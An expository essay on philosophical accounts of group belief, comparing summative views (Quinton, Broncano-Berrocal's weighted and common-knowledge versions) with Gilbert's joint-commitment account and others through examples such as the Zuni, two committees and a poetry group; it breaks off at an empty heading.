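# When does a group believe something? Summative and non-summative accounts of group belief

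## What it means to say that a group believes something

A group belief is a belief that someone attributes to a group itself, as in "the board believes the merger will fail". Journalists, judges and ordinary speakers often attribute beliefs to groups, from small committees to whole nations. Philosophers disagree about what makes these attributions true, a question in social epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief among people who rely on one another. On a summative account, a group believes something only if members of the group believe it, whereas on a non-summative account, a group can believe something that none of its members believes.

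Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, starts from ten ascriptions of belief to groups that he found on the internet. The groups vary widely. In one example, a jury can reject a law it believes is unjust. In another, the board of BP believes that a settlement over the Gulf of Mexico oil spill serves the company in the long run. Two others are that almost half the Russian population believes life without government assistance would be hard, and that the market is finally starting to believe Elon Musk will buy Twitter.

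The sentence about Russia is the easiest. It is about a share of the population rather than Russia as a unit, and it is true if a pollster asks people and finds that a little under half hold the belief. The sentence about BP is harder because two different facts could support it. Most of the directors may think the settlement is a good one, or they may have voted, some of them reluctantly, for a statement saying so, which now stands as the board's position. Usually both are true, so nobody needs to ask which one the reporter meant. Juries raise the same doubt, since a juror may go along with the others without changing her mind. The market has no meetings and no spokesman. A journalist who writes that it believes in the takeover has presumably asked few traders what they think and looked instead at the share price, which tends to climb towards the bidder's offer as traders bet on the deal.

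One response is to call all talk of group belief a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, by Deborah Tollefsen, gives two reasons against this. First, people hold organisations responsible for what they do, in court and elsewhere, and mean this literally. Responsibility of that kind seems to require real intentions. Second, ascribing beliefs to organisations helps people predict what they will do, which would be odd if the ascriptions were false. Neither reason is conclusive. Courts sometimes impose liability without considering anyone's state of mind, and the entry itself grants that false theories can predict well. But together the two reasons put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that ascriptions of group belief are never true.

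Statements about what groups believe may also be true in different ways. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) argues that no single account covers every case, and Christian List's division of collective attitudes into three kinds suggests the same. Broncano-Berrocal is also a pluralist, though he sees a drawback in mixing accounts too freely. If a population's belief is a tally of its members' beliefs, while a board's belief is an agreement on something no director need believe, then explaining why both count as beliefs requires some idea of what a belief is.

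### Belief and acceptance

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers usually expect belief to have four further features. First, it aims at truth, so a false belief is a mistake in a way that an unsatisfied desire is not. Second, it usually responds to evidence, though people hold some beliefs against all the evidence. Third, it guides action together with desires. For example, someone who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Fourth, nobody adopts a belief at will. Faria, in *Group Belief*, asks whether a person could choose to believe that the United States is still a British colony, or choose to stop believing in the rain while walking through it. People have at most indirect control over their beliefs, as they do over their body weight, which they can change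 by doing many things over a long time.

Philosophers dispute every item on this list. The last, that one cannot believe at will, matters most for groups, because committees do adopt views by deciding to. Tollefsen has replied, as she reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this inability may be an empirical fact about human minds rather than part of the concept of belief. If she is right, being able to decide what to believe would make a group an unusual believer but would not prevent it from having beliefs.

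Belief most resembles acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some purpose, which a person can do at will and without believing it. Faria's example is a lawyer who believes that his client is guilty but accepts, for the purposes of the trial, that the client is innocent, and builds his argument on that. He took up this stance when he took the case, and he can drop it when the case ends. A damaging new document may change his tactics without ending the acceptance, though it would strengthen his belief that the client is guilty. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, emphasizes that acceptance depends on context, because practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept something in one context but not in another. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence.

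In court, acceptance guides the lawyer's action much as belief would. A colleague who really thought the client innocent might make the same speech. The difference between them would show only outside court, for example in whether each would trust the client with the house keys. This makes the distinction hard to apply to groups. A hiring committee exists to settle one question and then dissolves, so it may have no second context in which its acceptance could lapse. This difficulty is part of the reason the claim persists that groups only accept things and never believe them, a claim Margaret Gilbert answers in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002).

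### Two meanings of "summative"

The literature draws the line between summative and non-summative accounts in two places, and the difference has consequences. In the article that set off much of the present debate, Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, describes a summative account as one that assumes that a group believes something only if most of its members believe it. Broncano-Berrocal and Faria use a weaker condition. Broncano-Berrocal calls it correlativism, a name he takes from Gilbert: if a group believes that p, then at least one member of the group believes that p. Faria writes the condition in the notation of modal logic, and with the claim p made explicit it reads:

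□(B(G, p) → ∃i (i ∈ G ∧ B(i, p)))

The box means "necessarily", B(G, p) means that group G believes p, and the part after the arrow means that there is some individual i who belongs to G and believes p. Whoever rejects correlativism holds the exact opposite:

◇(B(G, p) ∧ ¬∃i (i ∈ G ∧ B(i, p)))

The diamond means "possibly". A single possible case in which a group believes something that no member believes would make this second formula true and the first false.

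Correlativism holds that a group believes something only if at least one member does. It does not claim that one such member is enough. Faria imagines a Vatican Council in which half the members believe that women can be priests and half believe that they cannot. At least one member believes that women can be priests, yet nobody would say that the Council does. If one believer were enough, the Council would also believe both claims.

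An example from Broncano-Berrocal shows that the two definitions can classify the same view differently. A group has ten members, all entitled to a say, and its rules determine its opinion by points. An expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. The two experts believe a claim, which gives it ten points, and the other eight members believe it is false, which gives the denial eight. The claim therefore becomes the group's opinion. Suppose a philosopher says the group believes the claim because enough members with enough weight believe it. This view is non-summative under Gilbert's 1987 definition, because eight of the ten members believe the opposite, but summative under correlativism, because two members believe the claim.

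From here on, "summative" has the second meaning, so an account is summative if it entails correlativism and non-summative if it does not. This report mentions Gilbert's majority test, by name, only where it would change the classification. The main reason for this choice is that an argument against a majority requirement can leave correlativism intact, as the example of the ten-member group does. Broncano-Berrocal and Faria defend summative accounts in the weaker sense, so showing that a group can believe something without most of its members believing it is not enough to refute them.

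Correlativism also concerns belief in the same claim that the group believes. *Group Belief: The Cognitive Non-Summative Account* (2024) proposes that a group believes p if and only if a sufficient majority of members believe both that p holds given certain considerations tied to the group and that most of the others believe this too. Most members must therefore have fairly elaborate beliefs, but none of them has to believe p without the qualification. The account is non-summative by either definition. Individuals still matter on non-summative accounts, and a summative account can give a large role to the rules by which a group combines its members' opinions.

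### Four accounts and five questions

Most of the answers that philosophers have given fall under four accounts.

- On the simple summative account, which Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s, a group believes something when all or most of its members believe it.
- On the joint-acceptance account, which is Gilbert's, a group believes something when its members have made a joint commitment to let it stand as the group's view.
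- On the functionalist account, a group believes something when it has a state that does the work of belief, responding to evidence and guiding action in the light of the group's goals.
- On the interpretationist account, a group believes something when ascribing the belief to it is part of the best way to explain and predict its behaviour.

A joint commitment, in Gilbert's sense, is one that people make together, that binds each of them to the others, and that none of them can cancel alone. Her account is non-summative because people can commit themselves to upholding a view that none of them holds. The functionalist and interpretationist accounts are non-summative because their conditions for group belief don't mention members' beliefs at all, though in many actual groups those beliefs will explain the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013)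 illustrates the interpretationist approach with people trying to pull a car out of a ditch, where an onlooker can fairly say that the group wants the car back on the road. The entry also objects, justly it seems, that being open to this kind of interpretation is not obviously all there is to having beliefs, and that an interpretationist needs to explain what in the group's internal organisation justifies the ascription.

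Since the accounts make group belief depend on different facts, a verdict on any particular group needs answers to five questions.

1. Who are the members? Broncano-Berrocal considers the sentence "Facebook believes that remote work is less efficient". If Mark Zuckerberg believes this while most directors and major shareholders do not, one speaker will affirm the sentence and another will deny it, and they may agree about every individual. Much depends on the operative members, meaning those with authority to settle the group's view on a question, and on how much each of their opinions weighs.

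2. What do the members believe? The question concerns what each of them privately takes to be true, whatever they say in meetings.

3. What have the members agreed to let stand as the group's view? They may have done so by a vote, or by saying nothing when someone spoke for all of them.

4. Which state guides the group's action? It might be the chairman's conviction. It might also be a written policy or an entry in a database that no living member has read.

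5. Does the verdict depend on anyone's experience? Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, there being something it is like to be in a state. Faria quotes the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's description of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true. If that is right, a group can believe only if somebody is there to do the feeling, either the group itself or its members. Gilbert denies that a joint commitment needs a "single centre of consciousness", and a functionalist need not mention feeling at all. With juries and boards the question looks idle, since the members are conscious anyway. It stops being idle when the members are AI agents.

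A case that Faria takes from an unpublished paper by Gardiner illustrates these questions. A researcher shows 200 people photographs of ten birds. Each person ranks the birds by beauty, and then the group has to nominate one as the most beautiful. Everyone ranks BlueBird second. Each bird that some people rank first is ranked much lower by a larger number of people. After deliberating, the group nominates BlueBird.

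The group's 200 members have equal standing, and none of them believes that BlueBird is the most beautiful, though they have let that claim stand. On the simple summative account, the group lacks the belief, and correlativism alone gives that result. On the joint-acceptance account, the group has the belief, provided that the nomination amounted to a joint commitment. A functionalist or an interpretationist can't yet decide, because the story stops before the group does anything else. If the group went on to put BlueBird on a poster as the loveliest of the ten and defended the choice against critics, the case for a belief would be stronger. Nobody in the room is disposed to feel that BlueBird is the most beautiful, so on Cohen's description there is no belief to ascribe.

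Faria concludes that the 200 people accept the claim for the sake of consensus and that the group does not believe it. But each of them may well believe that BlueBird is the bird the group as a whole rates highest, and may have meant only that by the nomination. If so, the group's belief agrees with the members' beliefs, and the case seemed to be a counterexample to correlativism only because the group's belief was stated carelessly.

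## A nation in a poll and a tribe whose members keep quiet

Anthony Quinton gave the best-known statement of the simple summative account in his 1975 paper "Social Objects". He argued that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the group's members. In his example, someone who says that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* quotes the passage, which also calls such ways of speaking "plainly metaphorical".

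That last remark is stronger than the theory requires. If most industrial workers are determined to resist, the sentence about the working class is true, and Quinton has explained what makes it true. As Faria points out, a summativist can reduce a group's beliefs to those of its members without denying that the group has beliefs.

Quinton thought that only some statements about groups work this way. Broncano-Berrocal recalls two of his other examples. "The French middle class is thrifty" is about the people in that class, and is true only if most of them are thrifty. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" must be about the group as a whole, since a single aristocrat can't be arranged in a hierarchy. Quinton thought group belief was like thrift, but his critics think at least some group beliefs are more like the hierarchy.

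### How many believers make a nation believe?

In the Brexit referendum the British voted by 52 per cent to 48 to leave the European Union. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a headline saying that Brits believe the UK should leave. Many readers would take it as true, while others would object that 52 per cent is not enough. Both sides accept the figures but disagree about how large a share of Brits must hold the belief for the headline to be true. He therefore defines simple summativism as the view that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its members believe it. He deliberately leaves "significant" vague to allow for such disputes.

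No fixed number would do better. Richard Pettigrew, in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, imagines that 62,820,010 Russians thought Rasputin good in 1916 and 62,820,011 thought him evil. It would be a stretch to say that Russia believed him evil. Pettigrew adds that the opinions of the rest matter too. If 70 per cent thought Rasputin evil and the other 30 per cent had no view, he would be inclined to say that Russia believed him evil, but not if the 30 per cent thought him good. The required share also depends on what the listener will do with the information. A historian of climate science may be content to hear that a panel believes something when 70 per cent of its scientists do, but a minister about to base a policy on it needs to hear about the other 30 per cent.

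A vote is also imperfect evidence of belief. Pollsters learn only what people tell them, as List notes, and some voting rules give people a reason to misreport. When there are three options and the most popular one wins, someone who prefers the third may vote for the second to stop the first. A referendum with two options removes that motive, but someone may still vote to leave to punish the government. The result also leaves out the British people who didn't vote. The headline writer therefore has to infer the voters' beliefs from their votes, and then the nation's belief from the beliefs of its voters.

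The joint-acceptance account fits the headline badly. Broncano-Berrocal objects that populations are too loosely organised to make joint commitments. A defender could answer that people who take part in a referendum commit themselves to abiding by the result, but that is a commitment to a course of action rather than to a belief. Someone who voted to remain can abide by the result and still say that leaving is a mistake, without breaking any agreement about what the country thinks. A functionalist can doubt the headline because a recorded vote, though it guided what the government did, does not change when new evidence about trade comes in, whereas a belief should. The simple account is the only one of the four on which the headline is straightforwardly true, if 52 per cent is enough. It does not require the nation to feel anything, and it requires members to have experiences only if their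 individual beliefs do.

### Whose opinion counts, and for how much

Another of Pettigrew's examples is the claim that Russia, when it negotiated with Germany at Brest-Litovsk in 1917, at first believed the German demands would be milder than they proved to be. This claim is about a few diplomats, and what peasants in Siberia expected is irrelevant. Cases like this suggest a version of the summative account that counts only operative members, such as these diplomats. On this version, a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it.

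Broncano-Berrocal supports this version with a story about the United States Supreme Court, adapted from Brian Epstein. In the story, the Chief Justice chooses which justice writes the Court's opinion. Chief Justice Roberts assigns a case to Justice Kagan, and Justice Scalia, who has no authority to assign cases, gives the same case to Justice Thomas. Kagan and Thomas both publish, but only Kagan's text is the opinion of the Court. The story shows that authority can settle a group's official position. It is weaker evidence about group belief, because a court's opinion is a document, and Kagan could write one she does not believe.

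Even operative members may not count equally. In the ten-member group described earlier, everyone is operative, so on the operative-member version the group sides with the eight who reject the claim. But under the group's own rules, the two experts outweigh those eight. Broncano-Berrocal therefore proposes weighted summativism, on which a group believes something if and only if it is believed by enough members whose opinions have enough weight to determine the group's position.

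In a larger example of his, the gap between the weights and the head count is wider still. A group has twenty members, ten of them experts. Three experts' opinions count for 10 points each, a fourth expert's for 9, and those of the remaining six for 2 each. Each of the ten non-experts counts for 1. Two of the ten-point experts, the nine-point expert and two non-experts believe a claim, and everyone else believes its denial:

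- for the claim: 10 + 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 31 points, from 5 members
- against it: 10 + (6 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30 points, from 15 members

On the weighted version, the group believes the claim even though three quarters of its members, including seven of its ten experts, believe the opposite. If one of the two non-experts changed her mind, the group's belief would change too. Many people would call the result of such a count the group's official position rather than its belief. A weighted summativist can reply that the rules reflect whom the group trusts, and that a person who trusts one doctor over three friends also ends up with a belief that most of her advisers reject.

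### Beliefs that everyone hides

All these versions hold that the members' beliefs, once counted and weighed, are enough for the group to believe something. Gilbert denies this in *Modelling collective belief*, with an example that Broncano-Berrocal quotes. An anthropologist writes that the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest, believe that the north is the region of force and destruction. Asked for evidence, the anthropologist explains that each member believes this but tells nobody, because each is certain that the others do not believe it and would mock him. Gilbert, who invented the secrecy for her example, thinks that such an explanation would cast doubt on the claim that the Zuni believe this.

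If she is right, unanimous belief is not sufficient for group belief. Weighting members or counting only operative members doesn't help the summativist, since everyone believes the claim. A summativist can respond by adding a condition. On common-knowledge summativism, a group believes something if and only if (1) enough members with enough weight believe it, and (2) it is common knowledge in the group that they do. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Zuni lack even the first level of this knowledge, because no one knows that anyone else shares his belief.

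Something like this happens in real groups, and social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. Members privately believe one thing, think the others believe the opposite, and speak and act as if they agreed with the others. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. He also cites research on students who drink heavily together, although many privately dislike it, because each thinks the others are comfortable with it. In such groups, a tally of private opinions is a poor guide to what people will do together, which gives Gilbert's doubt some support. List adds that these patterns can collapse quickly once a few members speak up in public.

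The joint-acceptance account yields Gilbert's verdict that the tribe does not believe the claim, because nobody in the tribe has expressed any readiness to let it stand as the tribe's view. An interpretationist might hesitate to agree. If every family found some pretext for refusing to build on the north side of the village, an onlooker could predict the shape of the settlement by ascribing the belief to the tribe, even though any Zuni she asked would deny that the tribe believed it. A functionalist would ask whether the private fears also shape what the tribe decides together.

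Adding common knowledge does not help with another of Gilbert's examples. In Broncano-Berrocal's version, a Food Committee and a Library Committee have exactly the same members, all of whom believe that faculty members drink too much coffee. The Food Committee believes this too, but the Library Committee has no opinion because it speaks only on matters that affect the library. The committees still differ even if all the members know what the others think about coffee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a company's dress code committee and telephone committee, whose members commonly know that they all disapprove of spandex at work. If a group's beliefs depended only on what its members believe, including what they believe about one another, two groups with the same members could not have different beliefs.

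One reply is that weighted summativism already allows for the difference. The weights come from a group's rules, and the Library Committee's rules may give its members' opinions about coffee no weight. Broncano-Berrocal notes that this reply concedes Gilbert's assumption that a committee can have opinions only on the matters it exists to deal with. Other summativists, including Jennifer Lackey, reject the assumption and hold that what a group can believe depends on what its members can believe, whatever its constitution says. If the Library Committee had to decide whether to allow a coffee bar beside the reading room, its members would surely argue from the fact that their colleagues drink too much coffee, without first passing a motion to that effect. Perhaps, then, the committee had the belief all along and lacked only the authority to announce it. Most theorists side with Gilbert on such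 cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Angelo Corlett has defended the simple account against them.

Faria defends a more modest position, which he calls a minimal version of summativism. It consists only of correlativism, which the Zuni and Library Committee examples cannot refute because plenty of members have the belief in both. However, the minimal version does not specify when a group does believe something.

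### Believing for the group's reasons

On the cognitive non-summative account, Gilbert's objections are sound, but members still contribute beliefs rather than commitments. For a group to believe a claim, most members must believe it given considerations tied to the group, and they must be mutually aware that they do. These considerations include shared evidence and discussion, as well as the group's identity, its rules, its balance of power and its members' expectations of one another.

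The main example is a group of ten friends planning a camping trip. Suppose that each privately thinks Banff is the best place to camp but does not know that the others agree. If asked where they are going, any of them would say that they have not decided. They lack mutual awareness, as the Zuni do. Suppose instead that none of them thinks Banff is best, but each person's favourite is unacceptable to someone else, and after a long talk they settle on Banff. Each can believe that Banff is the best place given what the group is like, just as a driver can believe that a new car is the best buy but that an old one is best given her savings. On this account, the group then believes that Banff is the best place to camp.

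It is not clear why the group's belief should be unqualified when its members' beliefs are qualified. Each friend would say no if asked simply whether Banff is the best place to camp. If the group believes only that Banff is best given its members' preferences, its belief matches theirs, and the account becomes a summative one with a common-knowledge condition. If the group believes that Banff is best without qualification, the account has to explain how ten qualified beliefs combine into an unqualified one.

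The two committees are also a harder case for the account than they seem. A defender could deny that the Library Committee has the belief, because nothing about the library gives its members a reason to think about coffee. But the defence of the account also allows a party of climbers who see a bird to believe together that it is a falcon, which has nothing to do with climbing. If considerations that slight are enough for the climbers, a passing remark about coffee at a library meeting may be enough for the committee.

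### Why examples alone do not decide

Broncano-Berrocal gives another example alongside that of the Zuni, in which every member of a company's board finds the chief executive obnoxious. The next promotion depends on getting along with him, so they all act as if he were pleasant, and each concludes that the others like him. A major shareholder sends the directors a questionnaire, and each answers that he or she finds him obnoxious but that the others find him nice. The shareholder tells her fellow investors that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious but will not say so in public.

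What she says sounds true, even though the directors are in the same position as the Zuni. They all have the belief, hide it, and are wrong about what the others believe. The board case therefore counts against a common-knowledge requirement for group belief as much as the Zuni case counts for one. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that such intuitions are too unstable to decide between accounts, because a philosopher can adjust the details of a story until readers give the desired answer. He does not conclude that common-knowledge summativism is false.

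The two stories do differ in what the observer wants to know, which may explain the intuitions. An anthropologist describing a culture is interested in what people share openly, whereas a shareholder wondering whether to replace a chief executive is interested in what the directors privately think. A different purpose may change the verdict about the Zuni. An official who plans to move the market to the north side of the village would want to know that everyone secretly dreads the north, and he could fairly report that the Zuni believe the north is dangerous but won't admit it.

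Broncano-Berrocal's own remedy is reflective equilibrium, a method used in ethics and logic. Philosophers adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, then check the result against independent considerations. He lists eight judgements about cases, most of them in opposing pairs. By his count, the simple, operative-member and weighted versions of summativism, which he treats together, fit four of the eight, non-summative accounts also fit four, and common-knowledge summativism fits three. Opposing pairs would be expected to produce near-even scores, so the result depends on his further claim that summative accounts fit better with general features of belief, such as that nobody believes at will, because group beliefs can inherit these features from the members' beliefs. He rightly advises caution about this advantage, since Gilbert disputes that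 all beliefs must have these features.

### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

If the speaker's purpose affects the verdict, the word "believes" may stand for more than one thing. List distinguishes three.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes, made using a rule such as majority or average. It is mainly used by whoever makes the summary, and the group need not know about it. Different rules give different summaries, so there is no fact about what a population believes in aggregate until someone chooses a rule. The summary can also be inconsistent, because majority views on linked questions can contradict each other even when no member's views do.

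Markets produce aggregate attitudes from people's trades instead of their answers to a poll. List's example is a bet that pays one dollar if Barack Obama wins the 2012 election and nothing if he loses. A risk-neutral trader who thinks Obama has a 0.6 chance of winning will pay up to 60 cents for the bet, because that is its expected return (0.6 × $1). A market price of 60 cents can then count as the market's degree of belief, 0.6, that Obama will win. The price is an uncertain measure of belief because people also trade on guesses about what other traders will do.

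A common attitude is one that all members hold and are all aware of holding together. List explains its importance with the example of two generals on separate hills, who will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. However many confirmations they exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived, so the plan never becomes a common belief and neither dares to attack. People who meet face to face don't have this problem, and List suggests that public ceremonies exist partly for this reason.

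A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is an agent in its own right, with beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and the ability to act on both. List understands belief here in functionalist terms and defines an agent without mentioning consciousness.

These distinctions narrow the earlier disputes considerably. The British belief about leaving the European Union is an aggregate one. The Zuni belief about the north and the board's belief about its chief executive are aggregate but not common. Both committees have an aggregate belief about coffee, and a common one too if the members have talked. Only the Food Committee has a corporate belief about coffee, provided that a committee is enough of an agent to have corporate beliefs. A summativist and Gilbert could accept all of this and still disagree about which of the three kinds should be called belief.

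List ties corporate attitudes to a particular kind of group. Broncano-Berrocal, a different sort of pluralist, thinks that any group can have three kinds of belief, all of them summative: dominant beliefs, held by a significant percentage of members; operative beliefs, held by a significant percentage of operative members; and authorised beliefs, held by members with enough weight to fix the group's position. In his twenty-member example, the group has an authorised belief in the claim and a dominant belief in its denial. He also imagines a future Catholic Church in which most ordinary members believe that women should be bishops while the hierarchy believes that they should not. On his view the Church has both beliefs, but he denies that it believes a contradiction, because the two beliefs are of different kinds. The distinction also matters for blame, since it separates members who could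 have changed the Church's position from those who could not. But the question of what the Church believes has no single answer unless we specify which kind of belief we mean.

Pettigrew takes that difficulty as a reason to stop talking in this way. He finds far more than three meanings. Even when listeners know that a speaker is summarising members' opinions, they may not know which members the speaker means, how many of them must agree, or whether the opinions being counted are about the claim itself or the reasons for it. Corporate ascriptions vary too. Pettigrew thinks some groups have corporate beliefs only because they follow rules for arriving at an official view, and lack the goals and actions that would make them agents.

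Pettigrew worries that honest, well-informed speakers can mislead people. Suppose that the leaders of Bangladesh think Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, but most Bangladeshis do not. A reporter writes that Bangladesh believes the invasion is just, meaning that its leaders do. Readers abroad who know little about the country may think this describes its people, and some may hold it against Bangladeshis they meet. Or suppose someone says that the LGBT+ community believes marriage equality is a priority, meaning that most LGBT+ people do. Listeners who take this to be the position of an organised body will look for its spokesmen, and they will find people who are happy to speak for the community although nobody appointed them. He develops this second example from Adolph Reed Jr.'s criticism of talk of "the Black community" in the 1990s.

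Pettigrew recommends that we stop ascribing beliefs to groups wherever misunderstanding is likely, and say instead who believes what. He argues that little is lost, because a sentence doesn't convey its meaning to an audience that can't identify it. But his examples are imagined, and the psychological research he cites is about a related kind of sentence. People accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus when they learn that about 1 per cent do, yet they tend to infer from such sentences that a large proportion do. "Bangladesh believes" plausibly misleads in a similar way, but Pettigrew offers no measurements of this.

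The advice is also easier to follow for some groups than for others. A journalist loses nothing by replacing "Britain believes" with "52 per cent of voters chose". If a committee adopts a view that none of its members holds, she can report the vote and the members' private opinions separately, but she still has to decide whether the committee believes the view it adopted.

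## A poetry group that settles on an interpretation

Gilbert built her account of group belief on a case from *Modelling collective belief*, in which a poetry group adopts a view that none of its members need hold. The members meet regularly to read a poem, suggest interpretations and raise objections, until an interpretation emerges that nobody opposes and the group lets it stand. Suppose the poem describes an empty house, and the group decides that the poet is mourning his father. If a member later says without qualification that the poem is about a divorce, the others can rebuke her by saying, "But we thought it was about his father!" They have no grounds for complaint if she begins with "Personally, I think".

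Kocourek, in *Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy*, retells the story with the group judging whether a poem is good. One member says she loves it, another agrees, a third says she quite likes it, and the rest nod or keep quiet. Possibly none of them likes the poem. The first speaker may be fond of the author, the second may hope to impress the first, and the others may not feel like arguing. On Gilbert's view, the group still believes that the poem is good.

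### What the rebuke shows

Anyone who overhears the member's remark can disagree with it, but only the other members can accuse her of going back on what the group settled. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, explain this by saying that she owed it to them not to deny the group's view in that setting. They had a right to her cooperation, and because she violated it, they have the standing to rebuke her, even if it would be kinder not to. The simple summative account cannot explain this standing. If everyone on a bus happens to think the mayor is corrupt, a passenger who praises him doesn't wrong the others.

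The rebuke is good evidence that the members owe one another something concerning how they speak as members of the group. The others might instead be annoyed because the member misled them about her own opinion when she went along with the interpretation. But in that case the preface "Personally, I never thought so" should make things worse, since she is admitting that she misled them. In fact it removes the ground for complaint. Most of Gilbert's critics accept that the members owe one another this, but deny that they thereby have a belief.

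### From joint acceptance to joint commitment

Gilbert has stated her account in two ways. On the version given in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, which is close to her original "joint acceptance" model, a group believes that p if and only if it is common knowledge in the group that the members have individually, intentionally and openly expressed their willingness to accept p jointly with the others. On her later version, a group's belief that p is a joint commitment of its members to believe p as a body.

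The first version describes something people did, and the second describes the commitment that resulted. The second has the advantage of explaining how a group can stop believing something, since a commitment can end. Read literally, the first condition stays true forever once it is met, because nothing can undo the fact that people expressed their willingness.

Gilbert and Pilchman introduce joint commitment by first describing a personal one. In their example, Jake decides to go to the store. He now has a new reason to go, and all else being equal he ought to go, though not in a moral sense. He made this commitment alone, and he can cancel it alone by changing his mind. If Jake and Sue each made such a decision, there would be two commitments, and either person could drop out without asking the other.

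A joint commitment exists as soon as each person has openly expressed readiness to commit all of them together. They must do this openly because everyone has to know that everyone else is ready. Each then owes it to each of the others to act in accordance with the commitment. Unless they have some special understanding, it ends only when all of them agree to end it. In the poetry group, a suggestion and a round of nods are enough to create the commitment, so one member can't release herself from it by later changing her mind.

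The members have committed themselves to believing "as a body". Roughly, they must act and speak so that together they imitate a single believer, but each of them need not try to believe the claim. How much this demands depends on the claim. According to Gilbert and Pilchman, people who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke, whereas a collective belief in the big bang hardly affects what anyone does, except that they may not freely deny it in public.

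On Gilbert's account, no member has to believe the claim, because expressing readiness is an act that people can perform for any reason. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (Townsend 2015) discusses Gilbert's example of Roz, who thinks that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. Mark asserts forcefully that a defensive war is justifiable. Roz doesn't want an argument, so she says, "Yes, indeed." Either of them could now say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", and this would be true on her account even if Mark had asserted the opposite of what he thought. Members may well come to believe what they have to keep saying, but the account does not require it.

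Groups form such beliefs easily but can find them hard to give up. Andersen (2017) describes how Gilbert applies the idea to science, where a community's joint commitment to a theory can discourage members from pursuing their own doubts and incline them to ignore evidence against it. Members who dissent risk rebuke or even ostracism. This is a plausible account of why some scientific communities change slowly. It also raises a problem for Gilbert, because belief is supposed to respond to evidence, and the joint commitment that sustains the group's belief makes its members less responsive to it. She can fairly reply that individuals also cling to their opinions.

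### When officials settle the view

A poetry group has no officers, but in most large organisations a few people settle the group's view. Gilbert and Pilchman allow for this, since members may have jointly committed themselves to believing as a body whatever their leader says in certain settings. If the leader then declares that eating meat is wrong, all the members are committed to that view, including those who have not yet heard about it.

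Raimo Tuomela's positional account, presented in *Group beliefs* (Tuomela 1992), makes such roles central. On this account, a group believes a claim when its members, or their representatives, jointly accept it while acting in their proper positions, and thereby commit all the members to accept it and keep accepting it. The representatives are called the operative members, and the other members tacitly accept the claim, or at least ought to. So a political party could believe a doctrine that no member privately holds, provided the people entitled to set the doctrine jointly accepted it in their official roles.

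Tuomela applies this account only to what he calls normative group beliefs. He contrasts these with merely factual group beliefs, which concern only how personal beliefs are distributed among the members. He could therefore accept Quinton's account for the industrial working class and still apply his own to the party.

Political parties are a good test of whether these commitments constrain a group's members. Ouzilou uses an episode from French political history to argue that parties weaken their rivals by exploiting the constraints on those rivals' members. A party might, for instance, force a debate on an issue where many of a rival's deputies don't believe their party's official line, so that they must either defend it anyway or break with their party. The tactic would make little sense if a party's view were only a tally of its members' opinions, because a dissenting deputy would merely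 change the tally. But the tactic would work equally well against a party that accepted its line without believing it.

### A department and its candidate

Critics most often discuss an example from Jennifer Lackey, who rejects Gilbert's account. In it, a philosophy department has to choose one last applicant to admit to its graduate programme. After hours of discussion, all the members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified of those left, though none of them believes this. They all think she is the one the administration is most likely to approve.

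At first the case seems to favour Gilbert. Lackey points out that the department goes on to assert that Jane Smith is the best candidate, defend the claim to administrators and try hard to recruit her. The obvious explanation is that the department believes she is the best. It does believe this on the joint-acceptance account but not on the simple summative account, and correlativism alone is enough to rule the belief out.

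The obvious explanation is weaker because the members want to fill the place and believe that Jane Smith is the applicant they can get past the administration. That explains the recruiting and the speeches just as well. Suppose the administration announces that it will approve anyone the department picks. If the members drop Jane Smith the same afternoon, without learning anything new about her abilities, it would be strange to say that they had changed their minds about who was most qualified. An interpretationist would have predicted their behaviour better by ascribing to the department the belief that she was the safest choice. A functionalist would also deny that the department believed she was the most qualified, because its stance responds to news about the administration when it should respond to news about the candidate.

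Suppose instead that the department files its judgement, and next year's admissions committee relies on it when deciding what sort of applicant does well. Suppose too that the department withdraws the judgement when it discovers that Jane Smith's references were forged. A functionalist would then have much better grounds for saying that the department believed she was the most qualified, although the members' private opinions at the original meeting are the same in both versions. For Gilbert, the department has the belief in both versions, from the moment the members agree until they jointly give it up.

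Broncano-Berrocal mentions a similar case of Reza Lahroodi's. A church committee is known for its hostility to gay rights and holds that gay marriage is morally impermissible. Most of its members are open-minded on the subject but follow the church's line because of pressure to conform. The official view shapes the committee's decisions over a long period, and people bear the consequences, so it is more natural to call it a belief than it was with the department. But the harm and the duration don't settle whether it is a belief, because a committee could enforce a rule for decades while regarding it as only a rule.

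### Belief or only acceptance

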